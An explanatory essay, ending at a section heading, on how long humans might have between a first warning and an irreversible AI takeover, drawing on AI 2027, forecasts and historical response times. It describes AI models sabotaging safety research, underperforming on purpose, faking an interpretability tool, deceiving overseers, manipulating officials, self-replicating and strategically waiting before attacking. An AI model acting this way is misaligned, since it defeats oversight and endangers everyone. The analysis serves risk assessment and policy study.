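# The window between detectable warning and irreversibility in AI takeover scenarios

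## What the window is and when institutional speed matters

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity's future against human wishes. People who write about it often worry that governments, companies and international bodies act too slowly to prevent one. Whether an institution is too slow depends on the length of the window, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a threat and the moment after which nobody can reverse it. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law would be too slow to stop a danger that becomes permanent in six months, but would have ample time if the danger took thirty years.

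Estimates of the window run from decades down to minutes, and experts disagree about whether a takeover could happen at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) says that some researchers find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. Whether monitoring can do this depends partly on time, since a warning helps only if someone can still act on it.

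### The terms and the test

Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself using software tools, starts copying itself onto rented servers on 1 March, and that the traffic appears in its developer's network logs the same day. The log entry is the detectable warning, the first sign that a competent observer with access could have noticed, whether or not anyone looked. A week later an engineer sees the traffic and assumes it comes from a badly configured test. On 30 April a colleague works out what it is. The detection delay is 60 days, because it runs until someone recognises what the sign means, not until someone first sees it.

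The company then takes 45 days to verify the finding, decide what to do and do it. This period, the response time, ends on 14 June, when the action takes effect. Meanwhile the copies have kept spreading. After 30 May there are so many, in so many places, that nobody could restore control. That date is the point of no return, even if nothing visible happens that day, and the window is the 90 days before it.

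A response succeeds if

detection delay + response time < window.

Here the detection delay and response time add up to 105 days, so the company finishes 15 days after the deadline. Halving the response time to 22.5 days would let it finish about a week before the deadline, and halving the detection delay to 30 days would let it finish 15 days before. A day saved in detection helps as much as a day saved in response, although one may be much easier to save than the other.

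If the response still takes 45 days but the window is five years, the company could take a year to recognise the threat and still finish with almost four years left. Responding ten times faster would not change the outcome, which would depend on whether anyone decided to respond and whether the response worked. If the window is six hours, the company would fail even if someone recognised the threat immediately. Its response takes 1,080 hours, and making it a hundred times faster would only cut that to 10.8. The company would have to respond more than 180 times faster, which no reform of committees will achieve. Someone would have to make the decision before the event and leave a machine or a duty officer to carry it out.

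Extra speed changes the result only between these extremes, and the test gives the exact range. With a detection delay of 60 days, cutting the response from 45 days to 22.5 matters only if the window is longer than 82.5 days and no longer than 105. If the window is shorter, even the faster response is too late, and if it is longer, the slower response is fast enough. Nobody knows the window's length beforehand, so the value of speed is the probability that the window falls inside that range. An official who thinks the window is probably five years long, but might be three months, still has a reason to pay for a faster response.

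Other writers have reached much the same structure from different starting points. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) borrows from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, and treats control as needing a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each part can fail by being late: an indicator lags, a committee cannot reach a decision, or an action comes at the wrong moment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or constrain the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". A decision that cannot be undone can therefore be controlled only before it is made. Warnings, audits and published reports do not count as control on their own, and a working off switch counts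 only if somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each AI laboratory publish two durations for every new generation of system: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined before it started. They caution that a review's length does not establish its quality, and that control is not suddenly lost when the two durations become equal. They also want laboratories to record the time between a significant signal and an adequate assessment of it, which is the detection delay. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, this delay was about two months, even though the company had full access to its own systems.

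### When the threat grows

Many of the feared threats grow by multiplying, as infected computers do, or robots that build more robots. For these the window follows from the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double:

window = doubling time × log₂(size at the point of no return ÷ size when first detectable).

The logarithm is the number of times the agent's copies must double to go from detectable to unstoppable. If they become detectable at 1,000 and unstoppable at a million, they have to grow a thousandfold, which takes almost exactly ten doublings. The window is then 90 days if each doubling takes nine days, as in the example above, and ten hours if each takes one hour.

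Better detection lengthens the window, but only slightly when copies double quickly. If improved monitoring reveals the copies when there are 100 of them instead of 1,000, it adds log₂(10) doublings, or about 3.3, to the window. Any tenfold reduction in the number of copies needed for detection has the same effect, whatever the starting point. When copies double every nine days, responders gain about 30 days. That is enough for the 105-day response to succeed where it would otherwise have failed, provided that people recognise the fainter sign as quickly as they would have recognised the plain one. When copies double every hour, the same improvement adds only about three hours and twenty minutes.

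The doubling time has a much stronger effect on the window. Shortening it from nine days to four and a half halves the window to 45 days. Earlier detection alone would restore the lost time only if monitors noticed the very first copy.

The formula assumes steady growth, but real processes seldom grow steadily for long. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, ten doublings that begin at nine days last 59 days instead of 90. Early detection then gains about 38 days instead of 30, because the early doublings are the slowest. If growth slows because machines to infect or raw materials run short, there is more time than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't apply when the threat has no visible quantity that grows, as with an AI that hides its intentions until it acts.

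### Where the point of no return lies

The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied the date on which the window closes. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this is the day on which people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much, which may come years before any AI holds political power. The essay grew out of conversations about careers. People would ask him how long they had before AI took over, so they could judge whether a slow plan, such as a long degree, would produce results in time. He answered that the earlier date was the one that mattered for their plans. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control two years before AI attacks them.

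Three hypothetical cases illustrate how it could become too late to prevent an AI takeover before the takeover happens. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. The takeover might take years more, but the outcome is already fixed. In the second, there is no superhuman AI, but many narrow systems have become part of the economy, their abilities improve faster than safety techniques, and the money at stake creates too much political opposition for anyone to slow development. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and its use has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

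Kokotajlo also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares risks to humanity's survival with climate change, where the effects arrive long after the emissions that cause them. Ord advises people to focus on "the time of action" rather than the time of the event.

The logic is hard to dispute, because an action can prevent something only if it comes early enough. The cases illustrate how wide the gap could be between losing the chance to prevent a disaster and seeing the disaster, but they don't show that it will be wide. Each case assumes that persuasion and politics can no longer work, when people in that position would still be arguing about whether they could.

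Some readers of the essay had a deeper objection. They said that a point of no return depends on a planner's knowledge and options, and is not an event in the world. One of them compared it to dropping a ball, which gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. When it becomes too late to stop the ball hitting the ground depends on the net available. A net that can hold a ball moving at 20 metres per second has to be in place within about two seconds of the drop, and one that can hold a ball at twice that speed allows about four. On this view, people lose influence over AI through countless separate events. They lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything else to work on the problem. Another commenter went further, arguing that if "could" covers anything physically possible, someone could always type out the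 code of a perfectly safe AI, so there is never a point of no return.

Kokotajlo replied that the essay had defined the date in terms of a "we", a group that has some influence now, and that any loss of influence should be measured from what the group still has. The essay also allows that this influence may fade over several years and may already have begun to. The critic found this too much of an afterthought in a piece whose title refers to a date.

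The critic is right that the phrase is incomplete without a list of options, but the date does not depend only on what the planner believes. Once the net is specified, physics determines whether it will hold the ball at three seconds, and a planner can be wrong about it. Similarly, a company may believe it can still shut a system down and find that it cannot. Knowledge does matter in one way, because nobody can use an option that nobody has thought of. This makes a point of no return uncertain and dependent on preparation, but not subjective.

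Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in degrees and is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the example of the copied agent, the developer may run out of options on 30 May while a government with power over data centres keeps some until August. A statement about the window is therefore complete only if it names an actor and the means available to that actor. Giving an actor stronger means also lengthens its window, which most discussion of institutional speed overlooks. A government that has prepared a new way to intervene may gain more time than one that has only learned to decide faster.

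### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The point of no return comes when recovery becomes impossible. The window is still open while recovery is extremely costly, so the options that remain near the end may be terrible.

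Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases emergency planning on that distinction. Costly cases call for a response plan. Responders contain the AI by attacking what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity, and then remove it before restoring those systems so that the incident doesn't start again. In the most severe of these cases, they use last-resort ways to stop a rogue AI and accept catastrophic damage to their own infrastructure to avoid something worse. In impossible cases no response plan would help, so only work done beforehand matters. Gruetzemacher hopes that security engineering, such as hardware that refuses commands without human authorisation or power plants that people can shut down by hand, could turn some impossible cases back into costly ones, which would delay the point of no return. How well such measures would hold against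 a very capable adversary is an open question.

Response time also depends on how much harm the response would do. Leaders hesitate to give an order that would black out their own country, and they hesitate longer if nobody has prepared the hospitals and the food supply. Gruetzemacher expects them to authorise drastic measures more readily when they believe the harm is manageable, so reserves of food and medicine may save days of deliberation. Some losses of control could move faster than any human decision, and when the window is six hours, only an automatic response set up in advance is fast enough. For accidental losses of control, such as automated systems caught in a runaway interaction, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the trading halts that stock exchanges set in advance.

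*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a rival definition, in which loss of control means that advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This covers people who passively hand over control as well as systems that actively undermine it, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets the passive cases aside in its discussion of loss of control. Kokotajlo's critics would notice another difference, which is that whether a path is clear depends on what people can see at the time. A government might have no clear path in the first week of a crisis and find one in the second, so loss of control in the Singapore sense can begin while the window is still open.

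### How fast institutions move

Real response times cover about as wide a range as the windows do.

| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide ban on take-offs, United States, 2001 | 8:25 a.m., a controller recognises a hijacking | 9:25 a.m., the order goes out | 1 hour |
| Order to land all aircraft, same day | 8:46 a.m., first crash | 9:42 a.m., the order goes out | 56 minutes |
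| Clearing of US airspace, same day | 8:46 a.m., first crash | 12:16 p.m., last civilian flights down | 3½ hours |
| White House accord on AI | 29 September 2026, signing | 31 December 2026, first deadline | 93 days |
| EU AI Act | April 2021, proposal | August 2024, entry into force | 3 years 3 months |

The grounding of American air traffic on 11 September 2001 shows that a large institution can move quickly. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), which draws on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) files, recounts that more than 4,500 aircraft were in the air when the order to land came. The FAA had never carried out an unplanned shutdown of the national airspace. It had closed that airspace by 9:45, according to Chan's *Restrictions and Regulations*, and all the aircraft were down shortly after noon. Much of the speed came from people who did not wait for permission. *Improvising a Homeland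 Defense*, a minute-by-minute account by the 9/11 Commission's staff, describes how a manager at the FAA's Command Center asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop all departures. The Command Center stopped them while the executives were still discussing the question.

The ban on take-offs was fast, but it came too late to keep any of the four hijacked planes on the ground. Just before 8:25, a hijacker on American Airlines Flight 11 said over the radio, "We have some planes." The controller could not make out the words. He understood from the next message that the plane had been hijacked, but he had heard nothing to suggest that others were involved. A specialist went back to the tape, and at 9:05 the FAA's Boston Center confirmed to the Command Center that the hijacker had said "planes." United Airlines Flight 93, the last of the four to depart, had taken off at 8:42. A ban could have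 stopped it only within about 17 minutes of the radio message, but confirming what the hijacker had said took 40, so even an instant decision at 9:05 would have been too late to keep that flight on the ground.

The window for warning pilots was longer, because the hijackers did not seize United 93 until about 9:28. Boston Center asked for a nationwide cockpit alert within minutes of the second crash at 9:03. The 9/11 Commission's staff found no evidence that Command Center managers told their controllers to issue one. United 93 therefore had two points of no return, 46 minutes apart, one for each action that people on the ground might have taken.

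The same morning shows why response time should include verification. At 9:21 the FAA told the military that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, 35 minutes after it had crashed. Fighters took off from Virginia at 9:30 to intercept it, and were about 150 miles from the Pentagon when another plane hit the building. Banning take-offs on suspicion was reasonable because grounded planes can fly again the next day, but ordering an airliner shot down on suspicion is much harder to defend. Authorisation to shoot down airliners reached the air defence sector at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed.

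The White House accord moved on a scale of months. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. It contained safety promises but no dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). On 4 October, Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The first deadlines were set at a meeting on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, lists four goals with dates, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of December. Control standards and board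 reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Ninety-three days is quick for an agreement between a government and six competing companies, but it would still have missed the example's 90-day window. The count also leaves out part of the response. It starts at the signing, some time after people had recognised the problem the accord addresses, and ends when the companies have hired their auditors, who need not have found or changed anything by then. The accord is also nonbinding and carries no penalty for a missed date.

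Legislation takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply came a year later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, so legislators had to add rules for a kind of product the first draft had barely considered.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. He compares this to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, an ancient walking tree who needs a full day just to greet another tree, against an army that is felling his forest. Amodei grants that governments are often slow for good reasons, since they have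 grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also concedes that a faster legislature might have written the wrong law in 2023 and 2024, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take.

Treebeard's slowness matters in the story because the trees are already being cut down. Amodei compares the pace of legislation with the pace of the technology, but the pace of the technology is not itself a window. If a law takes three years to pass, two years of rapid progress make it too late only if something becomes irreversible within those two years.

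## AI 2027: control is lost two years before the attack

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the loss of control becomes irreversible much faster than that. The scenario begins in 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the "race" ending, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The "slowdown" ending, written afterward, branches off from a committee vote in October 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. They repeatedly asked what would happen next, and started again until they found the result plausible.

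The scenario's dates are guesses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team tried to get the main points right, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Most of the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for AI to start surpassing people at all work, though their median estimates were later. The gaps between events matter more than the year for estimating the window.

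### From automated coding to the attack

AI 2027 centers on an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In March 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-3 takes over the company's coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. OpenBrain's algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research slow it down. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human, and its copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

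| Date | Event in the race ending | Place in the window |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | Before the window |
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work | First detectable warning, then recognition |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Response fails |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes Agent-5, which it has designed to serve Agent-4 | Window closing |
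| December 2027 | Agent-5, now superintelligent, advises senior officials | Point of no return |
| 2028–2029 | AI directs a vast build-up of robots and factories | After the window |
| Mid-2030 | AI attacks with biological weapons | After the window |

OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's written rules, and it relies on Agent-4 to do the design work. Agent-4 has a different plan, and two odd results point to it. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if they had been putting some effort into doing the work badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also show copies thinking about deception and takeover when their work gives them no reason to. Either result could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest sabotage, and the safety researchers circulate a memo making the case.

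These results are the first detectable warning. The researchers recognise their significance within weeks, and they ask OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. Executives are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After the memo reaches the *New York Times* in October, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint oversight committee, which votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, the warning signs disappear, and the sabotage continues.

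Agent-5 then gives the committee the evidence its members hope to see, including a fake tool for reading the model's thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test case, then falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. By December, cabinet members and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, and Lifland also puts the point of no return in late 2027 or at the end of the year. The window therefore lasts three to four months, depending on when in September the signs appeared.

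The window starts in September, with the first evidence of an AI working against its developer. Starting it in January would make it almost a year long. That month the safety team found that Agent-2, if it ever got out, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection, but the tests measured only what the model could do. In April Agent-3 lied less as its training went on, but nobody could tell whether it had become more honest or better at lying.

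The end of the window is harder to date than its start. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. Nobody tries, because the officials who could give the order rely on Agent-5 for advice. A president who stopped trusting it in January 2028 might still have a chance of stopping it.

### Why the AI stays inside the company and waits

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, but it never tries to escape from its developer, as many people expect a misaligned AI to do at the first opportunity. Lifland explained on AXRP that the leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would have few machines to run on and would improve more slowly than the AIs it left behind. The further it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice and rally others against it. If it stays,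 the company supplies the chips, asks it to design its successor and gradually lets it make the strategic decisions. Officials then adopt it too, after seeing how productive it makes other people.

Lifland allows for exceptions. An AI that could not make its successor loyal would gain nothing by staying, so it might as well escape. An AI that could already build a biological weapon might also prefer to escape and bargain with the survivors, though Lifland thinks this would be harder.

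Very few people can see the warning signs when an AI stays inside the company that built it. At the start of 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials officially know what the newest model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to examine models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as release outside the company, so the institute sees nothing. The public, Congress and America's allies get their first warning from a whistleblower's leak in October. Without that leak, the takeover might have become irreversible before they had any warning.

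The attack comes about two and a half years after control is lost. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI directs human workers in building robot factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor meant to look after everyone, but the AIs design it to serve their own goals. In mid-2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the successor attacks.

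The AI can wait because it has little to gain by hurrying. An early attack might fail because people would still have nuclear weapons and most of the world's physical capacity. A delay of a few years makes almost no difference to an AI that plans to spread through space. Lifland says the main danger in waiting would be that humans retook control, which the AI in the story knows is extremely unlikely. He adds that the team did not think very hard about the exact timing.

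In AI 2027, the two years between the loss of control and the attack do not extend the window between warning and irreversibility. People are alive, richer than before and nominally in charge, but AI has subverted the monitoring system and captured the institutions that might have acted. Someone who uncovered the plot in 2029 would therefore be unable to act on the warning, however clear it was.

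The argument is weaker for early 2028. An AI that needs two years to build factories still depends on human workers, who could refuse to work. Lifland concedes that it may be "a bit of a weird combination" for the AI to be so sure it can control people while doubting that it can manage without them. In the scenario nobody refuses, because Agent-5 is too useful and too persuasive. Whether the point of no return falls at the end of 2027 therefore depends on how well a superintelligence could manipulate governments, which nobody can yet measure.

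### The same warning and a different vote

In the slowdown ending, the memo, the leak and the committee are the same, but two of the ten members vote differently, which reverses the 6–4 result.

OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside specialists, which gives it five times as much expertise in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The enlarged team isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same questions. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, which contradict one another. With proof that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries, OpenBrain shuts it down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

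All this happens within weeks of the vote, but by December it has used up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain can pull ahead again only because the president has used emergency powers to give it the computers of its American competitors, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a version in which people had more than two or three months to solve alignment, but could not make the geopolitics believable. In the ending they published, the developers' AI turns out to be safe, though they never have time to become confident that it is.

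In the race ending, an earlier committee vote would not have prevented the takeover. The committee votes about a month after the warning, with at least two months left to act. If the same ten people had voted on the first day, they would have had less evidence and the same fear of China. In November, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The committee might have voted to stop if its members had different motives, if OpenBrain had held a longer lead, or if China had already agreed to pause.

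Faster investigation might still have helped. The executives' best argument was that the evidence was circumstantial, and the interrogation that settled the matter in the slowdown ending came only after the vote. If the safety team had questioned isolated copies in September, the results might have swayed the two members whose votes decided the outcome. That would have required the outside specialists and the authority to take copies of Agent-4 out of service before anything looked wrong.

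OpenBrain's lead may be shorter than two months. Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, now expects a closer race than the scenario describes. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variant by Steven Veld, whom the AI Futures Project mentored, two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month. With that lead, OpenBrain could pause for only half as long. The variant also questions whether Agent-4 would allow itself to be shut down. The slowdown ending works only if Agent-4 is much better at research than at company politics, or if the committee locks the shared memory before Agent-4 learns of the decision.

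### How the speed of the explosion sets the window

The window is short because Agent-4 makes algorithms improve about fifty times faster than they would without AI, while committees and treaty negotiations move at their usual pace. If every technical step took four times as long, the window would last 12 to 16 months. A month of deliberation would then use less than a tenth of the window, instead of a quarter or more as in the scenario. Losing a two-month lead would also matter less, because AI would improve less in two months.

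Each advance makes AI better at research, but the next advance is harder to find. Whether research can accelerate like this depends on which effect is stronger. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the decisive skill is "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn the right lessons from them. Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less because the company cannot run enough experiments. In the model, the fastest explosions therefore happen when research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

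The project measures the balance with a ratio, b, which is the time that one doubling of AI's boost to research takes, divided by the time that the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes one month, then n doublings take

(1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b) months.

In the model behind *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7. Ten doublings would then take 3.2 months, and even an endless series would take less than 3.5. In the newer model's median case, b is 1.2 if only research taste improves, and ten doublings take 26 months. Progress in the full model is faster than this simple calculation suggests because new chips and better coding also contribute. The scenario itself follows the accelerating pattern. Its research boost rises from 4x in March to 25x in August, doubling about every 1.9 months, and then doubles again within a month.

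The project was very unsure which pattern was right. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. It also gave a 38% chance that takeoff, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, would be as fast as the older model's median. After adjusting the results by his own judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three. On AXRP he gave a median of two years and about a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. The scenario's nine-month takeoff is therefore well towards the fast end of what Lifland, one of its authors, expected.

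### Slow takeoff and the changing forecasts

The dispute about speed predates the scenario. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. He reasoned that an AI fairly good at speeding up research would arrive before one extremely good at it, and would already be changing the economy by then. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, and governments would see years of obvious disruption before the fastest phase began.

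Christiano now expects much less time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. His prediction is about when a takeover might come, not how long the window would last, but a takeover that soon would leave no time for a four-year doubling to happen first.

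The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, then earlier. Its December 2025 model put automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By April, coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

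A single assumption can greatly change forecasts of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and the AI Futures Model uses that trend to predict when coding will be automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model for being sensitive to single assumptions. Changing one of its 33 parameters, which governs whether each doubling in task length comes more easily than the last, could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

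In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged this weakness and instead gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The update also allowed for the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

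On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

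Most of these revisions change when the explosion begins but not how long people would have once it was under way, which depends on how fast AI improves after that.

### How much AI is speeding up research

The November revision relies on a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

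METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. An increase to 1.9 times the old rate adds 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if this estimate is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. The 80% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. METR stressed its uncertainty, and the public report omits the evidence behind METR's judgement that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change.

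Most of the tests in METR's combined score have clear goals and checkable answers, so they are a poor guide to research taste. The fastest intelligence explosions in the AI Futures Model depend on research taste. The evidence that an explosion may start soon is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would finish within months. Only an explosion that fast would leave a window as short as the one in *AI 2027*.

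In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

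## The industrial explosion: how long it takes to build an economy that does not need people

Algorithms can improve within weeks, but nobody can build a power station that fast. An AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people cool and repair, using electricity from plants that people operate. If it killed those people before it could replace them, its machines would soon stop. This is why the AI in *AI 2027* spends two years building robots before it attacks.

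AI's need for human labour is the strongest reason to expect a window of years. Until an AI is self-sufficient, meaning that it can keep its power, chips and machines running without people, humans can refuse to do the work it needs. How long it takes to become self-sufficient depends on the speed of the industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories. This has never happened, but data on existing factories give a rough idea of the pace.

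### From directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that pace for a world in which AI can already do people's mental work. The research organisation Forethought published the piece as a rough note to start discussion. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, whereas office work leaves documents and recordings for an AI to learn from. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful model at once after training it, but would need years to build a million humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

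In the first of Forethought's three stages, people still do the physical work under AI guidance. AI watches them through phones or other sensors, advises them in real time and uses what it learns to reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates the increase in output by multiplying three gains. Each worker produces about twice as much, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation triples output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The manual workforce also doubles as people who have lost office jobs take physical ones. The combined gain is twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold. The last doubling looks optimistic, since manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Without it, the gain would be sixfold.

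This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. It could come quickly because it requires no new machinery, but it leaves the AI just as dependent on human labor.

Robots take over that work in the second stage. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and this network can reproduce as a whole even if no single robot can copy itself. Many of the early robots may be humanoid because existing equipment fits the human body, but later robots could take other forms.

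The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger things. Small objects are quicker to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than large animals. An AI would probably be self-sufficient before this stage, so nanotechnology affects the window mainly if it comes early. If a superintelligence could develop it in a laboratory without first building a large industrial base, the process would skip most of the years in Forethought's estimate.

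### How long the first doubling takes

The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double with today's physical technology if AI supplied cheap and unlimited mental labour.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output consisted of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing would double its own capital in

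5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Forethought then lengthens this doubling time slightly, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also leaves out the cost of labour, roughly half of all costs, but Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for it. The largest correction is for AI managing the machines better. If that cut the time by a factor of two to four, the first doubling would take between six months and a year.

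The other method works out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, produce twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

A five-month doubling time is too fast, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners normally recover that cost over ten years of production, but the number of robots has to double in one, each robot must cover ten times as much of it. Building factories faster also costs more. A factory now takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require new ones within weeks. Forethought thinks these extra costs become small at a doubling time of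 about two years, so it raises its estimate to one or two years. It then roughly halves that estimate, to about a year or less, because perhaps half the cost of a robot pays for human mental work that AI would do cheaply.

The two methods agree partly because both end by assuming that AI roughly halves the time, an effect nobody has measured. Without that step, the first gives about two years and the second gives one to two years. Forethought's main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but its appendix concludes "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was high, with human workers building them.

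### Why most of the time comes at the start

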